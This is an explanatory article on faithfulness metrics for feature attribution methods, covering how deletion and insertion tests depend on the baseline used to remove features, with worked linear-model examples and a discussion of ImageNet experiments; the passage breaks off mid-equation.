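# Faithfulness metrics for feature attribution and the removal choices built into them

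## Why a test of faithfulness has to remove features

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine learning model by assigning each input feature a number that represents its contribution to that output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Developers use these numbers to check whether a model has learned a spurious pattern, and some researchers have proposed using them to produce the reasons that American lenders must by law give to applicants they reject.

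Dozens of feature attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings (cited in Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Researchers use faithfulness metrics to try to find out which method is right. Most of these metrics remove features from the input and measure how the output changes, so each needs a rule for what counts as removing a feature.

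### One rejected loan application

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in current job

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars, and the bank rejects anyone who scores below 5. An applicant with an income of $40,000, a debt of $20,000 and one year in the job scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the bank rejects them. The obvious attribution is (8, −6, 1), in which income raises the score a lot and debt lowers it.

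That list compares the applicant with someone with no income, no debt and no time in the job. The bank could also compare her with its average customer, who earns $50,000, owes $10,000, has spent six years in the same job and scores 13. Against that customer she loses 2 points on income, 3 on debt and 5 on her short time in the job, which gives (−2, −3, −5). Both lists are calculated correctly from the same formula, but they differ on whether her income helped and which feature mattered most. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that every additive attribution method (one whose scores split the output into a sum) needs a reference point, explicit or implicit, and that no method is free of assumptions.

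### Faithfulness, and the missing answer key

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, in the wording of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopts an older, much cited definition that refers to the model's "true reasoning process" instead. The difference matters for testing because anyone can observe a model's behaviour by running it, while its reasoning has to be inferred. Some authors call the same property "fidelity", and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of the formal definitions, treats the two words as synonyms.

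Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will mistakenly believe she knows why the model made that prediction.

Anyone can read the weights off the loan formula. An image classifier may have millions of weights spread over many layers, and nobody can read from them which pixels led it to label a photograph "dog". The training data do not show this either, because each label applies to a whole photograph. Even a record of exactly which pixels show the dog would not be enough, because the model may have used others. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the features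 that determine the true label from those that influence the model's prediction. Explanations have to be checked against the second kind, so if a classifier recognises dogs by the grass around them, a faithful explanation points to the grass.

Human judgement fails as a substitute for the same reason. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrated this with a sparse linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which weight times pixel value gives the true mechanism. This explanation scored 100% on the Pointing Game, a metric that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside an annotated box around the object. They then changed the weight of the top left corner pixel for all classes at once. This made the pixel the largest contributor everywhere but raised every class's score by the same amount, so no prediction changed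 and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell to 0, although the explanation was as true of the new model as of the old one.

Wang and Wang describe a vicious circle in which a user would already have to know how the model works to pick the right explanation method. Researchers can get around this by building artificial data in which they control what matters, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do, but they have no record of which features matter to a network trained on ordinary photographs. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

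The most common proxy is an experiment on the input. "Debt lowered this applicant's score by six points" is a claim about what the model would have done without the debt, so we can check it by running the model without the debt. Metrics do this in different ways. The deletion score tracks the output as features are removed in order of claimed importance, and the insertion score tracks it as they are added back to an emptied input. Infidelity compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left. In each case, somebody has to decide how to represent an application without a debt, because the formula above requires a value for debt.

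### Seven attribution methods

Several attribution methods also require a choice of how to remove features, because they compute their scores by removing features and measuring how the output changes. Others use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly.

Saliency, the simplest gradient method, reports the gradient itself. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which gives a steadier result when the gradient varies sharply between nearby inputs. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change from its baseline value. Its scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its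 output at the baseline.

The remaining three run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion overwrites one feature, or one patch of an image, and records how far the output falls. RISE covers the input with many random masks, each hiding about half of it, and scores each feature by the average output over the masks that left it visible. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats features as players, adds them one after another, and averages the change in output each one makes over all possible orders. Features not yet added are set to values averaged from the data.

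Applied to the rejected application, the seven methods give these scores:

| Method | Income | Debt | Years in job | Stand-in for an absent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2 | −3 | 1 | none |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | −3 | 1 | none |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −6 | 1 | zero, implicitly |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | −6 | 1 | zero |
| Integrated gradients from the average customer | −2 | −3 | −5 | the mean |
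| Occlusion with zeros | 8 | −6 | 1 | zero |
| RISE | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2 | zero |
| SHAP, drawing on other customers | −2 | −3 | −5 | other customers' values |

Methods that work in quite different ways produce similar attributions when they use the same stand-in for removed features, while integrated gradients produces different attributions when its stand-in changes. On a real network the methods match less closely, because the effect of one feature depends on the others and the methods combine those effects differently.

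*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) turned this observation into a framework. It describes a method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the results. These three choices can be combined freely, and the framework covers 26 existing methods. Occlusion and RISE both set features to zero and track the prediction. They differ only in the summary, which is the effect of removing one feature for occlusion and the mean output with the feature present for RISE. SHAP also tracks the prediction, but it removes features by averaging over data instead of setting them to zero, and its summary is the Shapley value. Gradient methods fall outside the framework because they measure the effect of infinitesimal changes and don't remove features outright, although integrated gradients still requires a baseline.

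Covert and colleagues also measured how much the removal choice matters on its own. They trained a model to predict from 12 census features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, combined each of six removal rules with each of five summary methods, and compared the resulting explanations for 256 people. Four of the rules gave similar explanations. The other two, which replace missing features with fixed default values or uniform random draws, gave very different ones. According to Covert and colleagues, the four rules give similar results because they all approximate the distribution of the missing features given the remaining ones.

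### Ways of making a feature absent

Removal operations require different information about the data, and some that work for one kind of input do not work for another.

| Operation | Image | Sentence | Row of a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with a fixed value | The region turns black, grey or the mean colour | A neutral placeholder takes the word's place | Debt becomes 0 or the average debt |
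| Blur, or extend neighbouring pixels | The region loses its detail | No natural counterpart | No natural counterpart |
| Add noise | Random amounts shift the pixel values | Random amounts shift the numbers that encode the word | A random amount joins the debt |
| Fill in with a generative model | The model paints a likely background | A language model proposes another word | A model of the customers supplies a likely debt |
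| Average over draws from data | The output is a mean over many fill-ins | The output is a mean over many substitute words | The output is a mean over other customers' debts |
| Drop | Some networks can skip the patch | The sentence gets shorter | A decision tree can follow both branches and weigh them |
| Train for absence | The network learns on partly blanked images | The network learns on partly blanked sentences | A separate model learns without the debt column |

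Covert and colleagues require that once a feature is removed, its original value has no influence on the result. Blurring does not meet this condition, because large, smooth shapes survive the loss of detail. A blurred photograph of a mountain, for example, still shows a mountain. Adding noise to a number, such as a person's debt, does not meet it either, because the sum still depends on the original amount.

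Averaging over data requires choosing which data to use. The marginal version takes debts from all customers, whatever their income, so it can pair a cleaner's wage with a property developer's loans. The conditional version takes debts only from customers who match the applicant on the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional version because only it is consistent with the rules of probability, but they acknowledge a drawback. If income and debt are correlated in the data, a model that ignores debt can still appear to depend on it because debt helps predict income, which is an error for anyone who wants to know what the model computes.

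Even in text, where deletion looks cleanest, removing words can add information as well as take it away. Comprehensiveness, a metric for language models that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, measures how much the predicted class's probability drops when the words an explanation has marked as important are deleted. But deleting "not" from a film review leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

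### Lost information and strange inputs

Many of these operations produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the model's training data. Photographs seldom contain sharp-edged grey squares, and few customers have a mortgage and no income. The model hasn't been trained to give sensible output on such inputs. If a classifier's confidence in "dog" drops after a grey square covers the dog's head, the head may have carried the evidence. The network may also have responded to the square's hard edges, in which case confidence would have dropped wherever the square was placed. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, trace this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR.

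An image made up entirely of the baseline should contain no evidence, so a classifier should give all classes nearly equal scores. Picard and colleagues checked this and found that the model confidently predicted particular classes for most of the baselines they tested, so these fills evidently introduce class evidence of their own.

The opposite error is also possible, in which removal leaves a feature's information in place. When Covert and colleagues removed pixels from images of handwritten digits by setting them to zero, every black pixel received a score of exactly zero, because black is already zero and the replacement changed nothing. But black pixels can carry information, since the empty gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9.

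One response is to address the problem in the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, defines faithfulness only relative to a stated family of interventions. The attribution must predict the effects of these interventions within a set tolerance, and the model must have seen such altered inputs in training. A classifier trained only on whole photographs does not meet the second condition when grey squares cover parts of the image.

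A researcher who grades an occlusion map with a deletion score removes features twice. Occlusion paints over patches to produce the map, and the metric paints over pixels to test it. Covert and colleagues warned that metrics which look neutral may favour explanations that share their way of removing features. If both steps paint with grey, a good score could mean that the map has found the pixels the network relies on. It could also mean only that the metric has repeated the operation that produced the map, including the odd effects of grey squares.

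## Deletion and insertion on a linear model

Deletion and insertion are the most popular faithfulness metrics, according to Picard and colleagues, and both grew out of an earlier test, pixel flipping. Nobody can work out the best score a feature ranking could get on a large network, because there are far too many orders to try. Simple algebra gives the best order for a linear model, and that order depends on what replaces a removed feature.

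### Pixel flipping, MoRF and LeRF

Bach and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised pixel flipping to test layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. They used images of handwritten digits with pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could remove a pixel by multiplying it by −1. The algorithm has three steps:

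1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Flip the highest-ranked pixel that is still intact and run the model again.
3. Record the model's score for the true digit, then go back to step 2.

Bach and colleagues flipped pixels in 1,011 images of the digit 3 and 983 of the digit 4. The score for the true digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and very slowly when they started with the pixels whose attributions were closest to zero. Flipping the top pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. They noted that flipping suits digits because nearly all their pixels are black or white. On photographs, they warned, a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

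Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They replaced the flip with a general function g that destroys the information at one location of the image. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the locations from the highest score down, the altered images are

x⁽⁰⁾ = x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

They called this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. To turn the resulting curve into one number, they took the average fall in the output over L steps and then averaged again over all images. This is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

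AOPC = average over images of 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

A higher AOPC is better. Removing features in the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), tests the bottom of the ranking, and a good ranking then keeps the output high for as long as possible.

Samek and colleagues chose a g that fills a square of 9 × 9 pixels with uniform random values. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want to tie the test to one specialised way of removing information. They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP got the highest AOPC on all three. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one collection, whose scenes were unlike the photographs the network was trained on.

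### RISE's two metrics

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE*, along with the attribution method of the same name. For deletion, they set a fixed number of the highest-ranked remaining pixels to zero, record the probability of the predicted class, and repeat until the whole image is zero. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first until the original is back, and a higher area is better.

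With d features, and leaving aside how many go at each step, the formulas are:

deletion = 1/d × Σ f(x with its top k features removed)

insertion = 1/d × Σ f(x with only its top k features present)

where k runs from 1 to d. Deletion is therefore AOPC turned upside down, if AOPC runs until nothing is left: the lower the average output, the larger the average fall.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave practical reasons for using a blurred canvas for insertion and a plain one for deletion. If restored pixels form an oval on a plain canvas, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because the restored regions have no sharp edges around them, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score. Blur worked badly for deletion, since a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These reasons concern how the classifier behaves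 on each canvas and leave open whether the two scores test the same thing. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still use this pairing and call it the standard.

RISE came out ahead on both scores. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, it scored 0.108 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.727 on insertion (higher is better). LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, scored 0.122 and 0.694. The deletion test removes pixels the same way RISE does, but that can't fully explain RISE's lead, because it also won on insertion, which uses blurring instead.

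### Insertion as deletion in reverse

If deletion and insertion use the same removal operation, an image with only its top k features present is the same as one with its other d − k features removed, so the model gives the same output for both. The insertion curve of any ranking is therefore its LeRF deletion curve read from right to left.

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write this as an equality between the two averages when the test removes every feature. Their sums differ slightly because one includes the intact image and the other the empty one, but the difference is the same for every ranking, so it doesn't affect which ranking scores best. Møller and colleagues reach the same identity in a different form, in which the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 if deletion removes the least important features first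 and measures how far the output moves.

The identity fails under RISE's pairing, because its deletion test produces partly black images and its insertion test produces partly blurred ones. Even when both tests use the same removal operation, they run the model on different images, because the usual deletion test removes the k most important features, while insertion keeps only those k.

### The best order

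Take a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ and suppose that removing feature i replaces its value xᵢ with a baseline value bᵢ. The output then falls by

Δᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

If Δᵢ is negative, the output rises. The fall is the same whether feature i goes first or last, because nothing in a linear model depends on combinations of features. A feature removed at step 1 lowers the output at all d steps, a feature removed at step 2 lowers it at d − 1 steps, and so on. The sum of the outputs over the d steps is therefore

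d × f(x) − [d × Δ(removed first) + (d − 1) × Δ(removed second) + … + 1 × Δ(removed last)]

By the rearrangement inequality, this sum is smallest when larger falls get larger multipliers, so the best deletion order runs from the largest Δᵢ to the smallest. Insertion has the same best order if it uses the same baseline, because restoring a feature raises the output by the same Δᵢ that removing it subtracts.

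The best attribution is therefore wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), or any list that ranks the features in the same order. Each removal rule has its own winner:

| What happens to a removed feature | Fall in the output | Methods with the best order |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes 0 | wᵢxᵢ | Gradient times input, occlusion with zeros |
| Its sign flips | 2wᵢxᵢ | Gradient times input, occlusion with zeros |
| It becomes 0.5 | wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) | Integrated gradients or occlusion from 0.5 |
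| It becomes the dataset mean | wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ) | Integrated gradients from the mean, SHAP drawing on the dataset |
| It becomes its blurred value | wᵢ(xᵢ − blurᵢ) | Integrated gradients from the blurred image |
| It loses a fixed amount c | c × wᵢ | Saliency, SmoothGrad |

On a linear model, a deletion score measures whether the attribution method and the metric represent feature removal in the same way. Integrated gradients, for example, gets the best score only when it uses the metric's baseline or another that produces the same feature ranking.

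The table also bears on Samek and colleagues' argument that their test gives LRP no artificial advantage because the test doesn't depend on LRP's rule that scores must add up to the output. On a linear model, LRP's basic rule gives wᵢxᵢ, which is the best possible attribution under pixel flipping, so LRP would have got a perfect result in the original test whatever the weights were. Random fills with mean m give wᵢ(xᵢ − m) in expectation, which matches LRP in general only when m is zero.

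The derivation uses signed scores. Many gradient maps for images discard the sign, which changes the ranking whenever a feature lowers the output. In the loan example from the previous section, the contributions measured from zero were 8 for income, −6 for debt and 1 for years in the job. Removing them in signed order (income, years, debt) gives outputs of −5, −6 and 0, which sum to −11. Ranking the same contributions by size alone removes debt second and gives −5, 1 and 0, which sum to −4, a worse deletion score.

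### Three features, three winners

Suppose w = (3, 2, 1) and x = (0.2, 0.6, 1.0), so the output is 0.6 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.8. The gradient is w, which ranks the features in the order 1, 2, 3. Gradient times input is (0.6, 1.2, 1.0), which ranks them in the order 2, 3, 1.

With a baseline of zero, gradient times input removes feature 2 first and leaves an output of 1.6. Removing feature 3 leaves 0.6, and removing feature 1 leaves 0. The deletion score, the sum of these outputs, is 2.2. Ranking by gradient alone gives outputs of 2.2, 1.0 and 0, for a score of 3.2. It does worse because it removes feature 1 first, which has the largest weight but a small value, so setting it to zero changes the output little.

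If removed features become 0.5 instead, the falls are −0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Removing feature 1 now raises the output by 0.9, because its value goes up from 0.2 to 0.5 and its weight is large. The best order is 3, 2, 1, which is also the order integrated gradients gives with a baseline of 0.5. If removal subtracts 0.1 from a feature, the falls are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the gradient gives the best order.

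| Order of removal | Method that gives this order | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.5 | Subtract 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Gradient | 3.2 | 10.2 | **7.0** |
| 2, 3, 1 | Gradient times input | **2.2** | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Integrated gradients from 0.5 | 2.4 | **7.4** | 7.4 |

Each order has the best score in one column. Scores in different columns are not comparable, because the output ends at 0 in one and at 3.0 in another. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, instead measure the area between the curve and a straight line from f(x) to the output at the baseline. If the model has no interactions between features, a random order then scores exactly zero on average. In the example, the straight line sums to 2.8 for the zero baseline and 8.8 for the baseline of 0.5, so the gradient is worse than a random order for both baselines. It is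 better than random only when removal subtracts a fixed amount, where the line sums to 7.2.

RISE deletes features by setting them to zero but inserts them into a blurred input, and these two choices can also favour different rankings on this model. If the three features are neighbouring pixels, blurred so heavily that each takes their average value, 0.6, the model's output is 3.6. Restoring the features in the order 3, 2, 1 gives 4.0, 4.0 and 2.8, which sum to an insertion score of 10.8. The order that scored best on deletion with zeros, 2, 3, 1, gives 3.6, 4.0 and 2.8, which sum to 10.4, so no ranking gets the best score on both tests.

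### The propositions of Picard and colleagues

Picard and colleagues state two propositions about linear models, each with a proof, to show that the sensitivity of these metrics to the baseline is fundamental and not specific to deep networks. Only one of the propositions is correct as printed.

According to the proposition about the zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all minimise the deletion score, and the derivation above confirms this. The printed proof omits the minus sign in front of the sum it minimises, in which the feature removed first has the largest multiplier. Without that sign, minimising the sum would put the smallest contribution first, but the stated conclusion correctly puts the largest first. The proof also gives integrated gradients half its true value on a linear model, which doesn't change the ranking.

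The result requires integrated gradients to start from zero and RISE to hide each feature independently. In practice, RISE draws its masks on a coarse 7 × 7 grid and enlarges them, so neighbouring pixels are hidden together and a pixel's score includes some of its neighbours' contributions.

In the other proposition, removing a feature means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it. Picard and colleagues state that saliency and SmoothGrad then minimise the deletion score. But the noise averages 0.5, so removing feature i changes the expected output by +0.5 × wᵢ, raising it when the weight is positive. To keep the curve low, the features with the smallest weights should go first, which is the reverse of the order the proposition gives.

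In the example, removing the features in the gradient's order gives expected outputs of 4.3, 5.3 and 5.8, a total of 15.4. The reverse order gives 3.3, 4.3 and 5.8, a total of 13.4, and gradient times input gives a total of 13.9. The gradient's order is the worst of all six possible orders, and the same algebra shows that it is the worst on every linear model whose weights are not all equal. The proof misapplies the rearrangement inequality. With the noise added, the sum has a plus sign, so it is smallest when the largest multiplier is paired with the smallest weight.

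Picard and colleagues add a corollary that the methods best for deletion are also best for insertion. This holds for both removal rules, but under the noise rule the best order for both deletion and insertion is from the smallest weight to the largest.

The proposition still fails if the noise has an average of zero. The expected output then stays at 2.8 however many features have received noise, so every order has an expected score of 8.4 and the test cannot distinguish between methods. Saliency wins only if the noise has a negative average, as when removal subtracts 0.1.

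Their main conclusion still holds, since the baselines of 0 and 0.5 alone produce different winners on the same linear model. Their more specific claim, that noise favours methods based on the gradient alone, fails, so it can't explain how such methods rank under noise in their experiments on image classifiers. Those experiments also replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. On a linear model, replacing a feature with a random number between 0 and 1 is equivalent on average to using a baseline of 0.5, under which the gradient comes last of the three orders in the example. Replacing features with noise that averages zero is equivalent on average to using the zero baseline, under which gradient times input wins.

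### Is the dependence a defect?

Picard and colleagues conclude that the deletion metric is questionable because the best-scoring method changes. Hama and colleagues analyse the same kind of test. They call the choice of baseline, or reference input, a "policy" and hold that a good one depends on the purpose of the study and on the model.

Hama and colleagues give the example of an adversarial image, with a few pixels altered so that the classifier assigns it a different label. A deletion test that replaces the original pixels with the adversarial ones shows that the label depends on only a few pixels. An insertion test that starts from a blurred background may show that it depends on many. They consider both results correct because the tests measure different things.

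This position works well when someone has a particular comparison in mind, as with the rejected loan applicant and the bank's average customer. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know which attribution method is best in general, because a photograph doesn't determine whether black, grey or a blurred copy is the relevant comparison. Preparing the data can also unintentionally change what a value such as zero means. Gevaert and colleagues rescale their data so that each pixel averages zero, so setting a pixel to zero gives it the average value instead of making it black. On a linear model, this routine rescaling also changes the gradient times input attribution from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ).

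Not every faithfulness metric has this dependence. Infidelity gives the gradient a perfect score on any linear model, because the gradient predicts the effect of every perturbation exactly.

### Beyond linear models

Hama and colleagues show that part of the result also holds for additive models, in which each feature contributes its own term to a sum, even a nonlinear one. In these models, the fall Δᵢ is also the feature's Shapley value, so ranking by Shapley value gives the best order.

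The best deletion order for an additive model, which removes the features that lower the sum most first, is also best for any increasing function of that model. Logistic regression is an example, since it converts a weighted sum into a probability. This order gives the lowest possible sum after every step, and therefore the lowest probability. The argument covers a choice between two classes. With a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, the probability of one class also depends on the scores of all the others, so the argument does not apply to the probabilities that Petsiuk and colleagues tracked.

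Interactions between features break the result. Take f(x) = 10x₁x₂ + 6x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Features 1 and 2 contribute only when both are present, so each has a Shapley value of 5, while feature 3 has a value of 6. Ranking by Shapley value removes feature 3 first, which leaves an output of 10, and then feature 1, which leaves 0. The deletion score, the sum of these outputs, is 10. Removing feature 1 first leaves 6, and then removing feature 3 leaves 0, for a better score of 6. But this order does worse on insertion. Restoring features in the order 1, 3, 2 gives outputs of 0, 6 and 16, a total of 22, while starting with feature 3 gives 6, 6 and 16, a total of 28. The metrics disagree even though both use a zero baseline, because removing either feature 1 or feature 2 eliminates their joint contribution, and restoring it requires both.

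In practice a ranking based on Shapley values can still do well. Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore and on a problem from particle physics. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many subsets of the features, had the best scores overall. Integrated gradients scored nearly as well and was much faster to compute.

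## Eleven baselines and the ranking of attribution methods on ImageNet

On a linear model, each baseline has its own best attribution method. Image classifiers are far from linear, and the choice of baseline would matter little in practice if they responded to black, grey and noisy patches in much the same way. Picard and colleagues tested this on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which combines small neighbourhoods of pixels into larger ones. The vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and processes them as a sequence.

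For the deletion test on the ResNet50, they scored over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs. They left the methods at their default settings and changed only what replaces a removed pixel. Their 11 baselines fall into four groups:

| Group | What replaces a removed pixel |
|---|---|
| Noise | A random value between 0 and 1, or a random value from a bell curve centred on 0 |
| Single value | Zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, or a random colour |
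| Local | The photograph's own mean colour, a pixel from elsewhere in the photograph, or a pixel from nearby |
| Spectral | The photograph rebuilt from its component waves after shuffling either their strengths or their positions |

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed substantially from one baseline to the next. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could favour a method by picking the baseline that suits it. Insertion, which they tested with the same 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations, gave a much more stable ranking. On the vision transformer, with nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, the deletion ranking was as unstable as before and the insertion ranking was less stable than on the ResNet50.

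Picard and colleagues present these results as charts of ranks, without measuring how similar the rankings are. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues did measure this for a similar test in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps, such as random noise, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using black, white and two kinds of random fill. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is based on the order of every pair of methods and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For pixel flipping, τ between some fills was below 0.2, which means that at least two in five pairs of methods were in a different order. For Selectivity, a version of the test that removes patches of 14 × 14 pixels, τ stayed above 0.85. The effect of the fill evidently depends on the size and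 shape of the pieces removed.

### Where the insertion score comes from

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion's stable ranking comes from a flaw. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the baseline, so the classifier has to process many images that look nothing like a photograph. To measure how strange each altered image is, they computed the distance from its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, to those of the nearest training image.

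On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. The two differ because only steps with a high output add much to either score. With a good ranking, the output in a deletion test is high only at the start, when the photograph is almost intact. In an insertion test, it rises after a few steps and stays high, so much of the score accumulates while most of the image is still baseline. A better ranking therefore gets a larger share of its insertion score from out-of-distribution images.

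Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, had already found that deletion and insertion both produce strange images. They ran the two tests on 100 photographs of birds with a ResNet50 that identifies the species, and plotted the network's activations on a two-dimensional map alongside those for 500 unaltered photographs. Once deletion had blacked out 40% of an image, its point was far from the unaltered ones. Blurring, which insertion starts from, also moved the points away, though less far. This evidence is weaker than Picard and colleagues' measurements because a two-dimensional map distorts distances, but it supports the same conclusion.

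Picard and colleagues attribute the stable ranking to insertion starting from a fully replaced image, which is unlike the training data. In their account, insertion rewards the methods that bring the image back towards the training data in the fewest steps, and which methods do this depends little on the baseline. They did not test this explanation separately, and the vision transformer results complicate it. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image there too, but its ranking depended more on the baseline. They attribute this difference to the transformer's architecture and training.

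Stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a metric, since one that ranked methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. In the linear model, a feature's effect on the output depends on what replaces it, which suggests a simpler explanation for deletion's instability than strange images. Strange images can't be the main reason, because most of the deletion score comes from familiar ones.

The deletion and insertion scores use only the order of the attributions, which is another limitation that no choice of baseline can fix. Gomez and colleagues sharpened an attribution map by exaggerating the differences between its values. The map went from diffuse to concentrated, but the order of its values stayed the same, and so did both scores. They proposed also measuring the correlation between each region's attribution and the change in output when the test removes or restores that region.

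For the ResNet50, RISE reached a correlation of 0.57 when the test blacked regions out, and the other methods reached between 0.31 and 0.36. When the test restored regions to a blurred image, no method had a correlation above zero. RISE also sets pixels to zero, which may explain its lead in the first test.

### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues propose that a good baseline should remove the information in the region it covers and keep the resulting image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the logits fell as the baseline replaced more of the image, because a network that finds evidence for a class gives that class a large logit. They measured closeness to the training data by the distance described above.

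None of the 11 baselines met both conditions. The ones that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. Picard and colleagues point out that a patch chosen without regard to its surroundings breaks the image's structure, making the image at least slightly strange.

The two measurements aren't fully independent, however, because a strange image can lower the logits even if the information is still there. Wang and Wang ran pixel flipping with zeros and with random noise, and concluded that lost information and strange, isolated pixels both lower the output. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from counting the effect of strangeness as information removal.

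### Filling in with a generative model

A generative model seems to offer a way out, because it can replace a region with realistic content that fits its surroundings. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested this with a diffusion model, an image generator that can paint plausible content into a gap. They compared it with four other fills:

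- the dataset's mean colour
- the matching region of a random training photograph
- a colour taken from the same photograph
- an algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap

The R-OMS score, computed separately for each fill, is the average probability that the classifier still gives to the original class as patches of the photograph are replaced in random order. A high score is meant to indicate that the classifier's outputs are reliable.

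The diffusion model scored highest. Regions taken from training photographs scored poorly, although each was realistic, because the original and inserted content gave the classifier contradictory evidence. Blücher and colleagues also compared a vision transformer's behaviour on diffusion fills with its behaviour when it skipped the missing patches, which requires no fill. The probability curves and the network's internal activations were very close in the two cases.

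A high R-OMS score can also mean that the fill has put the evidence back, which is why Picard and colleagues object to generative fills. They use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises an animal by the snow behind it. If an attribution method correctly identifies the snow as the evidence in a photograph of a husky, the deletion test removes the snow first, and the generative model, given the husky and the remaining snow, paints in more. The classifier's output barely falls, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. If the test removes the husky instead, the model fills the gap with snow and adds to the evidence.

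In another example, one attribution map selected pixels at random and the other selected them in a structured way. The diffusion model rebuilt nearly the same image from the pixels left after each deletion, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores.

Generative fills suit some questions but not others. A fill that depends on the rest of the image measures what a region adds beyond what its surroundings already reveal. In the husky example, a patch of snow adds little because there is snow all around it, so testing whether the classifier relies on snow requires removing all the snow. Generative fills also take much more computation.

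### A baseline optimised for one network

Picard and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be the same for every image, since a fill that adapts to the image carries information about it. They also conclude that it should differ between networks, because what counts as empty for a classifier depends on its training, even if a fill such as a grey square looks empty to a person.

Their own baseline is an image that produces activations as close as possible to zero just before the last layer. To find it, they treat an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase), and solve

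φ* = the φ that minimises ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))‖²

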